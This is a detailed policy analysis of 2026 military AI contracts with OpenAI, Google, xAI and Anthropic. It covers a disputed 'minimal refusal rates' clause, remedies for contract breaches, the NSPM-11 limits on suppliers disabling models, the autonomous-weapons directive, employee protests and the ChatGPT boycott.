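In September, The Intercept published a contract paper labeled "P00003" that raised doubts about OpenAI's claim to full discretion. The paper expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement and requires the company to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't describe the problem sets or specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce.

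OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026. It indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract, also called P00003. Together, the two documents seem to show that OpenAI accepted the clause three weeks before it announced its classified agreement.

The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed that the paper was the signed version withdrew that confirmation within hours, saying the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, then suggested that the paper might be a draft. He promised to explain fully how the Pentagon came to release it, but stopped answering the reporters' questions. Days later the lawyer wrote that the paper "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

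OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said more narrowly that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Read literally, his statement doesn't rule out the phrase in an earlier version that is no longer active, or different words with the same effect.

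The contract of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The heading suggests that special models for national security remained part of the deal, though it doesn't show whether the definition changed.

No corrected version of P00003 appears to have become public by early December 2026. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, shows that the end date of OpenAI's prototype agreement moved from June 2026 to June 2027. So at least one modification took effect, but the entry doesn't include its wording.

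The papers show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, but they don't show that OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI's account could be true despite the signatures of 6 February if the parties removed the phrase before signing and the Pentagon later released the wrong draft. The lawyer's first answer counts against that account, but the lawyer may have assumed that the Pentagon had released only final contracts, as The Intercept had requested.

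Even a signed clause would not prove that OpenAI had supplied a model without safeguards, because a model that rarely refuses can still have classifiers around it that block some requests. Without the clause, the model might still rarely refuse, since OpenAI could reduce refusals by choice. But a binding duty to minimize refusals would contradict OpenAI's claim to full discretion, at least over the model's training. The Pentagon could resolve most of the doubt by releasing the signed definition of "Mission Models".

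## What happens when a term is broken or the law changes

If the military used a model for something the contract forbids, the company would have to learn of it, establish that it was a breach, and then find a way to respond. The rules may also change after the contract is signed. In June 2026 the White House ordered changes to the weapons policy that OpenAI's contract cites, and to how much control any supplier may keep over a model in military use.

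### Learning of a breach

In the earlier example, a combatant command buys phone-location records and uses a model to profile a million Americans, which OpenAI's March addition forbids. OpenAI might find out if a classifier flags the requests, a cleared researcher happens to read some of them, or an engineer working with the command hears about the project.

OpenAI's page about the agreement doesn't explain what would happen next. OpenAI would need a senior manager, and probably a lawyer, with government clearance to hear about the project. The government would therefore have some say over who at OpenAI could learn of the government's own breach.

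Nothing public shows that Google or xAI can see how the military uses their models on classified networks, so they may have to rely on journalists, lawsuits and leaks to find out. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the company's tools had been involved in the strike on the Iranian school. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the military had labeled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If a model was involved, someone reading the requests might have taken the school for an ordinary military target.

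Congress might eventually learn more than the suppliers do. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its AI safety tests with lawmakers. Many of the incident reports would presumably be classified. In July the Arms Control Association wrote that it was uncertain whether the draft rules would pass.

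### Deciding whether a term was broken

If OpenAI did discover the profiling, the command could reply that it was looking for foreign agents and had picked up the Americans' records incidentally, so the tracking wasn't "deliberate". Tillipman points out that the government is the first to interpret the terms, so the work could continue while the two sides argued. The contract sentences OpenAI has published name no court or arbitrator and set no deadline. OpenAI would also have to make its case with classified evidence, most of which the government would probably hold.

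*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz of NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Anthropic dispute left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress may set the limits on domestic surveillance. Nguyen favors Congress. A law would help a supplier in OpenAI's position, because a court could then apply a public rule instead of interpreting one word in a secret contract. The Senate draft would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but courts would have to interpret that wording too.

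### What the company could then do

OpenAI has said, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms," and that it didn't expect this to happen. The published contract language contains no termination right, so the only public evidence of one is OpenAI's statement.

The comparison with "any contract" is also too simple, because standard federal purchasing contracts generally require a supplier to keep working while the two sides resolve a dispute. The 2025 awards fell outside those purchasing rules, so OpenAI may have negotiated better or worse terms for its classified work.

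Even a clear right to terminate would be a poor remedy for most real breaches. OpenAI would have to stop serving the whole department to stop one military command, and the profiles that command had already built would still exist. Competitors that also accept lawful use could take over the work. OpenAI's managers would also remember how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. They would probably not end the agreement over one disputed project, and the Pentagon can predict that.

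Smaller remedies would be more useful. OpenAI could block that kind of request, suspend the command's access or insist that the command delete the profiles. The discretion OpenAI claims over its safety stack would allow it to block the requests. It has published nothing about the other two remedies.

Google reportedly has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. That term doesn't rule out a right to terminate, since ending the service altogether is different from stopping a particular operation. It also doesn't prevent Google from objecting to something unlawful, but the government decides first what is lawful. If Google's limits on surveillance and weapons are worded only as what the system "should not" do, crossing them may not be a breach, and Google would then have no clear ground for terminating.

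For xAI, the public record contains no limit that the military could break, apart from the law, and no description of a remedy.

| Company | Stopping one particular use | Ending the agreement after a breach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Could block it in software, if it has the discretion it claims | Says it could | OpenAI's description; neither right appears in the published sentences |
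| Google | Reportedly no veto over lawful decisions, and a duty to help adjust filters | Unknown | Press reports |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | No published terms |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No technical means, according to the California court | Unknown; the government acted first | Court findings |

### Whether OpenAI's contract fixes the law

OpenAI says the government couldn't avoid a breach by changing the rules, because the company's contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today".

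A contract can fix the version of a law it refers to. Lawyers call this a static reference, while a dynamic reference follows later changes to the law. A static reference in OpenAI's contract would hold the Pentagon to the old standard even if the law became looser. The Pentagon would still have to follow a stricter law, because the contract permits only lawful purposes.

Only the published reference to Directive 3000.09 is clearly fixed to one version, because the contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. The contract also cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names and don't identify a version. Congress has amended both laws since. The contract cites Executive Order 12333 without a date, and a president can amend that order without Congress. The contract also mentions "applicable"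 Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. If the Pentagon withdrew such a directive, it could say that the directive no longer applied.

The dated reference applies only to the sentence about testing AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The sentence before it bans independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control", without tying those requirements to a date. If a new directive allowed software to choose the targets for a weapon that today needs an operator to choose them, OpenAI could still insist on realistic testing under the 2023 version. But the Pentagon could answer that the ban no longer applied because its policy no longer required human control.

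OpenAI could argue that the two sentences are next to each other and that both sides obviously had the same directive in mind. The Pentagon could argue that the parties dated one reference and could have dated the others, but didn't. The Pentagon has the better argument on the published wording. An unpublished clause could reverse this, for example by defining every law in the contract as the version in force on the day of signing. OpenAI's claim may well rest on such a clause, but the company hasn't quoted one.

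Even if the contract froze the wording of the laws it lists, their interpretation could still change. The Justice Department could issue an opinion that declares more surveillance lawful, much as it did during the War on Terror.

NSPM-11 has already changed some of the policies that were in force when OpenAI signed. It rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House text also rescinds the guidance issued under Biden's memorandum. If OpenAI's contract preserves all the relevant policies of February 2026, some of that guidance might still apply to the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models. But the contract's published sentences don't mention the guidance, so OpenAI would struggle to rely on it.

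### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and it requires him to have the directive reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive, which dates from 2012, has never had a fixed revision schedule. Each annual review could move the Pentagon's policy further from the version in OpenAI's contract.

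No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a version it hasn't released. The 2023 directive was public. If its replacement were secret, outsiders could no longer check what "Department policy" requires, and OpenAI's weapons clause depends on that policy.

The White House order gives only general instructions for the update. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and match the rest of the memorandum, which directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The order doesn't specify whether Hegseth should keep the directive's standard of human judgment.

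Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone could properly analyze the risks to American troops within 90 days. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an incident could lead to restrictions on American access to bases and airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He requested answers by 26 June, and shortly before then he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office.

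The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 allows weapons with no human in the loop if they pass the required reviews, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If the new directive made the official's description a rule, Pentagon policy would require human control far more often, and OpenAI's weapons clause would therefore cover far more cases.

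Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official under Biden, was less worried than Gallego. He thought the update had been coming anyway and could make the document easier for the public to understand, though everything would depend on its content. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. Commanders do have good reason to reject defective weapons, but that is less reassuring about a weapon that works well and leaves people out of the decision. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put the human role in the use of force into law.

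Others saw a chance to fix the definitions. Just Security argued for tightening them without a complete overhaul. CSIS went further and proposed treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive could then cover a server that ranks targets, so officers could no longer approve its lists in bulk without anyone asking whether the whole arrangement was an autonomous weapon. The change would apply whichever company supplied the model. The House version of the defense bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive, but according to the Arms Control Association it is less specific than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon.

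### NSPM-11 and a supplier's power to stop a system

NSPM-11 also addresses the fear that a company might switch off a model during a war. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reported that it calls for working more closely with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. The memo's assurance provision directs agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on, without the government's "knowledge and approval".

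A company couldn't take any of these steps on its own, but the grammar leaves some doubt about whether approval would excuse all of them or only a modification. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* applies the exception to all of them, as does Nguyen, who sums up the rule as no "kill switches". This reading makes sense, because the government has no reason to forbid a shutdown it has agreed to.

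The government understandably worries about losing access to a model during a conflict. If a ship's crew were using a model to tell incoming drones from friendly aircraft, and the supplier withdrew it or installed a filter that started rejecting the crew's requests, people could die before anyone at the company understood what had happened. The White House wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and the appeals court that upheld one of Anthropic's designations found a similar worry reasonable.

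This provision seems to conflict with OpenAI's claimed power to update its classifiers. Anthropic, which couldn't shut Claude down, was closer to what NSPM-11 requires. The memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement through "contractual clauses or other means", so a promise by OpenAI not to use its power without approval might be enough, but it would limit the company's "full discretion".

The seriousness of the conflict depends on the kind of change. If the Pentagon asked OpenAI to loosen a classifier and OpenAI declined, OpenAI would have modified nothing, so the provision doesn't obviously prevent it from keeping safeguards that the government accepted at the start. A small repair to a classifier probably isn't a "material" modification. A new safeguard is more difficult. If OpenAI discovered the profiling of Americans and added a classifier to block it, the system would stop doing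 something the command relied on. Under NSPM-11, OpenAI should need the government's approval for that change, even though the classifier would enforce OpenAI's own red line.

OpenAI and the Pentagon could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which updates OpenAI may make alone, or by letting the Pentagon test each update before it takes effect. Neither has published such an arrangement.

Termination raises a similar conflict. The Next Web reads the provision in NSPM-11 to mean that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own. If that reading is right, terminating the contract, which is OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach, is the kind of act that NSPM-11 tells agencies to prevent. A company might have to keep serving a customer it believed was breaking the contract, at least until the government agreed to let the company stop. Even routinely retiring an old model might need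 approval if a military unit still relied on it.

However, the memorandum directs agencies, not companies, and it doesn't change existing contracts. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, written for government contractors, describes the memorandum as "an implementation document". OpenAI would keep whatever rights it negotiated in February until it accepted a change or the agreement ended. Whether the Pentagon has asked for new terms since June isn't public.

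The Pentagon would have a strong position if it did ask. The White House told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers subcontractors, which would include a company that supplies its model through another firm, as Anthropic did through Palantir. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year for national security, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

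The Council on Foreign Relations, which published the two assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, says in its introduction that NSPM-11 targets companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The memorandum doesn't quite say that. Its assurance provision concerns a company's power to stop or change a system, and a contractual ban on two uses doesn't give a company that power. Anthropic's exceptions might therefore have been compatible with NSPM-11, although Hegseth's January order on lawful use would still have ruled them out.

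Critics have mostly attacked the memorandum's safeguards and the people who will apply them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The text supports some of that criticism. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which was already forbidden, and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. It also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, which Horowitz considers the right approach. But he doubts people will trust this White House to carry it out, and asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

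A narrower rule could also address the government's fear of a sudden shutdown. A contract could require several months' notice before a supplier withdraws and forbid any change during an operation, while still letting the company leave if the military broke the terms. NSPM-11's plan to bring in several suppliers makes this more practical, because the military could move its work to another model during the notice period. The Pentagon did something similar with Claude in 2026, when it allowed six months for the phase-out and kept using the model in the meantime.

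## Company policy, staff and customers

A company's published principles, its employees and its customers can all limit what it will sign. Staff and outsiders can hold the company to its principles, though it can usually rewrite them. Employees can refuse to do the work or leave, and customers can stop paying. Google and OpenAI came under this kind of pressure in 2026. OpenAI added language to its contract within days, while Google signed looser terms despite a longer campaign by its staff.

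### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2018 Google was a contractor on Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyze drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its software because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work after Google decided not to renew it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

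Google then published AI principles that listed "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the fullest account of what became of these promises. Turner, the research scientist who had called the classified deal "shameful" on X, writes that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. In the same year DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

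Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. According to Turner, Hassabis justified the change by saying Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner points out that the second statement can't be true if Google deleted the prohibitions.

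Google now weighs each project separately. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said the company was "leaning more" into defense and national security contracts, according to Claw Times, relaying a Business Insider story based on a recording. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, said at the same meeting that the test was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". That test can still stop a project, since Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. But a drone swarm has an obvious use that reviewers can judge in advance. Turner objects that under the classified agreement, Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses it will never hear about.

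The 2018 wording might not have prevented the agreement. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued that its "principal purpose" was not to injure anyone, even if an officer used it to rank targets. The ban on surveillance would have been harder to get around. The old principles would mainly have helped employees, who could have asked managers to explain how Google could permit any lawful use when it had published a list of things it would not do.

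### The campaign inside Google

Turner began organizing in February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* cites an earlier New York Times count of more than 100 signers and reports that they wanted Google to adopt the same two limits as Anthropic. In March, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, signed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

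Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that would have forbidden untargeted profiling and targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defense. A review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to give its AI staff a yearly report of the times it overruled that body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy employees. Turner says that they never gave him an assessment and that managers kept assuring him Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

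This is one participant's account, and Turner acknowledges that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away.

The campaign had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes an 18 March New York Times story in which people familiar with the talks said some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. The court brief added to their concern that Google might back out again. The staff may therefore have delayed the agreement. They may also have given Google a reason to accept terms that reassured the Pentagon, such as Google having no veto, though there is no direct evidence of that.

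The best-known protest came at the end of the negotiations. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of employees sent a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 April. The Next Web counted more than 580 signers, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The Washington Examiner repeated the Washington Post's figure of more than 600. The employees asked Pichai to "reject any classified workloads", because otherwise harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

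The demand that Google refuse all classified work went much further than Anthropic's limits, since Anthropic already did classified work and wanted to continue. But the signers had a good reason to ask for more, because Google could enforce such a refusal by itself, without seeing what its customer was doing. Turner signed the letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

News of the signed agreement came out within about a day. Google told the Washington Examiner that providing its models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It said it helps the government with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. These examples explain why Google wants defense work, but none seems to need a permission as wide as "any lawful government purpose".

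### Why Google's staff had less influence than in 2018

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed.

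Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had learned from the protest against the project. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees now find it harder to organize. She also thought that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers.

The government had also made refusing riskier. Google lost a contract in 2018, but in 2026 it could see the Pentagon trying to cut Anthropic off from the whole defense industry. Competitors had already accepted similar terms, which made it easier to present the agreement as normal. Unlike Maven, which was one project that Google could leave, a general-purpose model has no single use for staff to campaign against.

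Turner had concluded early on that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers left, and that only a few people were hard to replace, so he concentrated on Dean. He doesn't disclose what Dean said when they met, but infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean did leave in August to found a startup with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner updated his essay to welcome the departure, but noted that no public information connects it to the Pentagon.

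Others have left explicitly in protest. Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who said management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon agreement, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month because he considered Google's oversight of military AI inadequate. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews, gives his reasons and Google's reply that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and protects staff who raise concerns. None of these departures is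 known to have changed the agreement.

### What Altman told OpenAI's staff

OpenAI had also given up an earlier restriction. It still prohibited military use in 2023, according to *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over Pentagon Deal* (Editor J, 2026), but had a Pentagon contract by the summer of 2025.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Altman sent his employees a memo saying that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. He also told them that OpenAI was seeking its own classified deal. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wanted a contract that allowed everything apart from uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses.

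That sentence is fairly close to the agreement OpenAI signed. Unlike Anthropic's two exceptions, Altman's formula would forbid a use only if it was illegal or unsuited to the cloud, and analyzing purchased data about Americans is arguably neither. He also wrote that a private company can't outrank elected government, according to Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*. Emil Michael made a similar argument against Anthropic. So the deal was less of a reversal than it seemed. But employees who read only that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines could easily have expected stronger terms.

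Altman announced the agreement the next night. Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, citing The Atlantic, notes that he was already negotiating when he publicly supported Anthropic's position on weapons. The memo had, however, told employees about the talks.

By then, workers at Google and OpenAI were signing a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Nolan's story on the court brief. Just after the deal, nearly 100 of the signatures were from OpenAI workers.

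Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly that OpenAI had acted too hastily, and Altman soon conceded that it had.

### The customer boycott

A campaign called QuitGPT was asking people to cancel ChatGPT before OpenAI announced the deal. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that the campaign had other grievances, including ICE's use of AI. By 27 February, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* was citing the campaign's figure of 1.2 million participants. The deal therefore can't explain all those pledges, and a pledge doesn't prove that anyone cancelled.

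App data gives a better idea of the reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Over four days, uninstalls averaged 200% above the previous month's level. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday, and on 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

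ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on that Saturday, but people may use the app less on weekends anyway. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2%. A large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve few people if uninstalls are normally rare.

The effect lasted beyond the first weekend. ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), which used Sensor Tower figures reported by The Verge. Some of that increase may reflect growth in the number of people who had the app.

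Apptopia, another analytics company, gives monthly figures in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and its later editions for each app's share of daily American users among the leading chatbot apps. These figures help separate the boycott's effect from ChatGPT's existing decline.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | Nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
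| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost about three percentage points in February, almost entirely before the deal, and about three more in March, so the boycott did not noticeably speed up its decline. Apptopia found that ChatGPT's downloads rose by 8% in March. Claude's growth accelerated, so the dispute may have helped Anthropic more than it hurt OpenAI. But Claude had been rising since late January, and Apptopia credited its success up to the end of February largely to a better product and advertising.

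Epoch AI (2026), a research group, surveyed representative samples of American adults and found that weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March, then stayed about level into April. It warned that the survey could not show why use rose.

The loss was small for OpenAI's business. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) equates 10 million weekly users with about 1% of ChatGPT's total. At that rate, even if all 1.2 million people in the campaign's February count had been users and had left, OpenAI would have lost roughly 0.1% of its weekly users.

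### How far the pressure explains the March amendment

OpenAI announced the additional surveillance wording on Monday 2 March, three days after the deal. It said the wording made its principles "as clear as possible" and that the Pentagon had shared its commitment all along. Altman was more candid, writing "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" in a post quoted by MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). He also called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic".

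The timing suggests that the backlash was the main reason OpenAI reopened the text. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that the parties had still not signed the new wording the day after OpenAI published it. If the companies' lawyers had planned the addition, OpenAI could have waited to announce a finished contract.

It is harder to know whose pressure mattered most. Legal critics probably influenced the content, because the new sentences deal with purchased data, which those critics had identified as a gap in the first version. Employees were an important audience, since Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported that Altman's post was a memo he had already sent them. Customers may have added urgency. The boycott looks minor in the monthly data, but on that Monday OpenAI's managers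 had only the weekend's data, which showed uninstalls soaring.

The pressure doesn't explain why the Pentagon agreed, but the Pentagon had a strong reason to help OpenAI out of a public embarrassment. It had just ordered its contractors away from Anthropic and needed another leading model on its classified networks. A few days earlier, by Amodei's account, it had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about bulk data.

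The backlash achieved much less on weapons. The announced additions left the weapons clause unchanged, although the joint letter had objected to autonomous killing as strongly as to surveillance. The backlash also did not stop OpenAI from pursuing military work. In the fall, the company hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the appointment as part of a trend toward defense projects.

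Google faced no comparable public reaction in April, even though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to the magazine suspected that Google hoped people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI. Gemini is also harder to boycott than ChatGPT, because Google builds it into Android and its search engine.

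### xAI

xAI seems to have faced almost none of this pressure. There is no known staff letter, protest resignation or organized boycott over its Pentagon agreement. The joint letter was for the leaders of Google and OpenAI, and it gathered most of its signatures after xAI had already signed. The objections to Grok's military use came mainly from Senator Warren and from officials inside the government, who had no say over what the company agreed to.

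Grok's share of daily American chatbot users rose from 12% to over 15% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia. Nearly all of that growth came before the agreement became public, so it isn't evidence of whether customers minded. But xAI signed while its audience was growing, with no visible sign that military work would drive users away.

Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon even if Google had refused. He still thinks Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier.

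## Whether the rivals' agreements weakened a common minimum

Turner's coalition would have needed a set of limits that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all willing to defend. Their public statements suggest they were close to having one. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its red lines were "generally shared by several other frontier labs". In April, Google told Axios that the consensus against mass surveillance and unsupervised weapons included both the "private and public sector". But these statements were not promises to one another, which would have been much harder to abandon quietly.

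### Whether a common minimum ever existed

The four companies had made no joint commitment on military use, and their red lines differed. OpenAI had one against high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems, which was not among Anthropic's two limits or in Google's statement. Anthropic and Google also set different limits on weapons. xAI had published no red line and was the first to accept the Pentagon's standard. A minimum shared by every leading company could include only limits xAI was willing to keep, so in the strict sense there probably never was one.

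Until late February, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic's two limits were something like a minimum for every classified task that needed a leading model. This minimum existed because of Anthropic's head start, not an industry agreement, and it would last only until the Pentagon cleared a second model. After that, the limits on classified work would depend on what the next companies signed.

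### A simple model of the bargaining

The government accepts a supplier's limits only as long as the burden of replacing that supplier, R, is greater than the value of unrestricted use, U. R includes rebuilding software, retraining staff and working with a poorer model in the meantime. U is whatever the government expects to gain from the uses that the limits forbid.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose unrestricted use is worth $200 million to the military, and replacing its only supplier would cost $500 million. Switching would leave the government $300 million worse off, so it accepts the supplier's limits, even if officials dislike them.

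Then a second company installs an equally good model on the same networks and asks for no limits. Moving the work now costs only $100 million, and the government gains $100 million by doing so. The original supplier has lost its bargaining power, even though its product and terms are the same.

If the second company insists on the same limits, the government would pay $100 million to move and gain nothing, so it stays with its current supplier. A common minimum works this way even with ten suppliers, provided that none of them drops the limits. A supplier that does drop them also needs a good model to win the government over. If its model is so much worse at ordinary work that using it costs the military another $150 million, R rises to $250 million and the limits survive.

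The government may also care about precedent, because if it accepts one supplier's limits, the others may ask for the same. If avoiding that were worth $400 million, refusing the limits would be worth $600 million in all, and the government would drop even a supplier that cost $500 million to replace.

| Situation (invented figures, in millions of dollars) | R, cost of replacement | U, worth of unrestricted use gained | Government's better choice |
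|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, with limits | 500 | 200 | Accept the limits |
| An equally good rival without limits | 100 | 200 | Replace the supplier |
| A much weaker rival without limits | 250 | 200 | Accept the limits |
| Every rival has the same limits | 100 | 0 | Accept the limits |
| One supplier, but giving way sets a precedent | 500 | 600 | Replace the supplier |

If all the companies hold out, they share the military's business on their preferred terms. But if one expects another to give way, it would lose the business by holding out, so it may as well sign first. Secrecy adds to the pressure to sign, because no company can check what its rivals have accepted in a classified contract. Altman, for example, could only guess at xAI's terms.

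This model leaves out a lot, including anger, politics and the possibility that a company thinks a use is wrong. It is mainly useful for identifying the facts that matter: how good the alternatives to Claude were, when they became available and on what terms.

### What happened in February

Claude still had no substitute on the classified networks in February, so the simplest form of the model predicts that the Pentagon would have accepted Anthropic's two limits. Instead, the Pentagon cut Anthropic off.

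One explanation is that officials expected R to fall soon. xAI had signed four days earlier, and a senior official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would accept the same standard. People familiar with those two companies told Axios this was much less certain, so the Pentagon was taking a risk.

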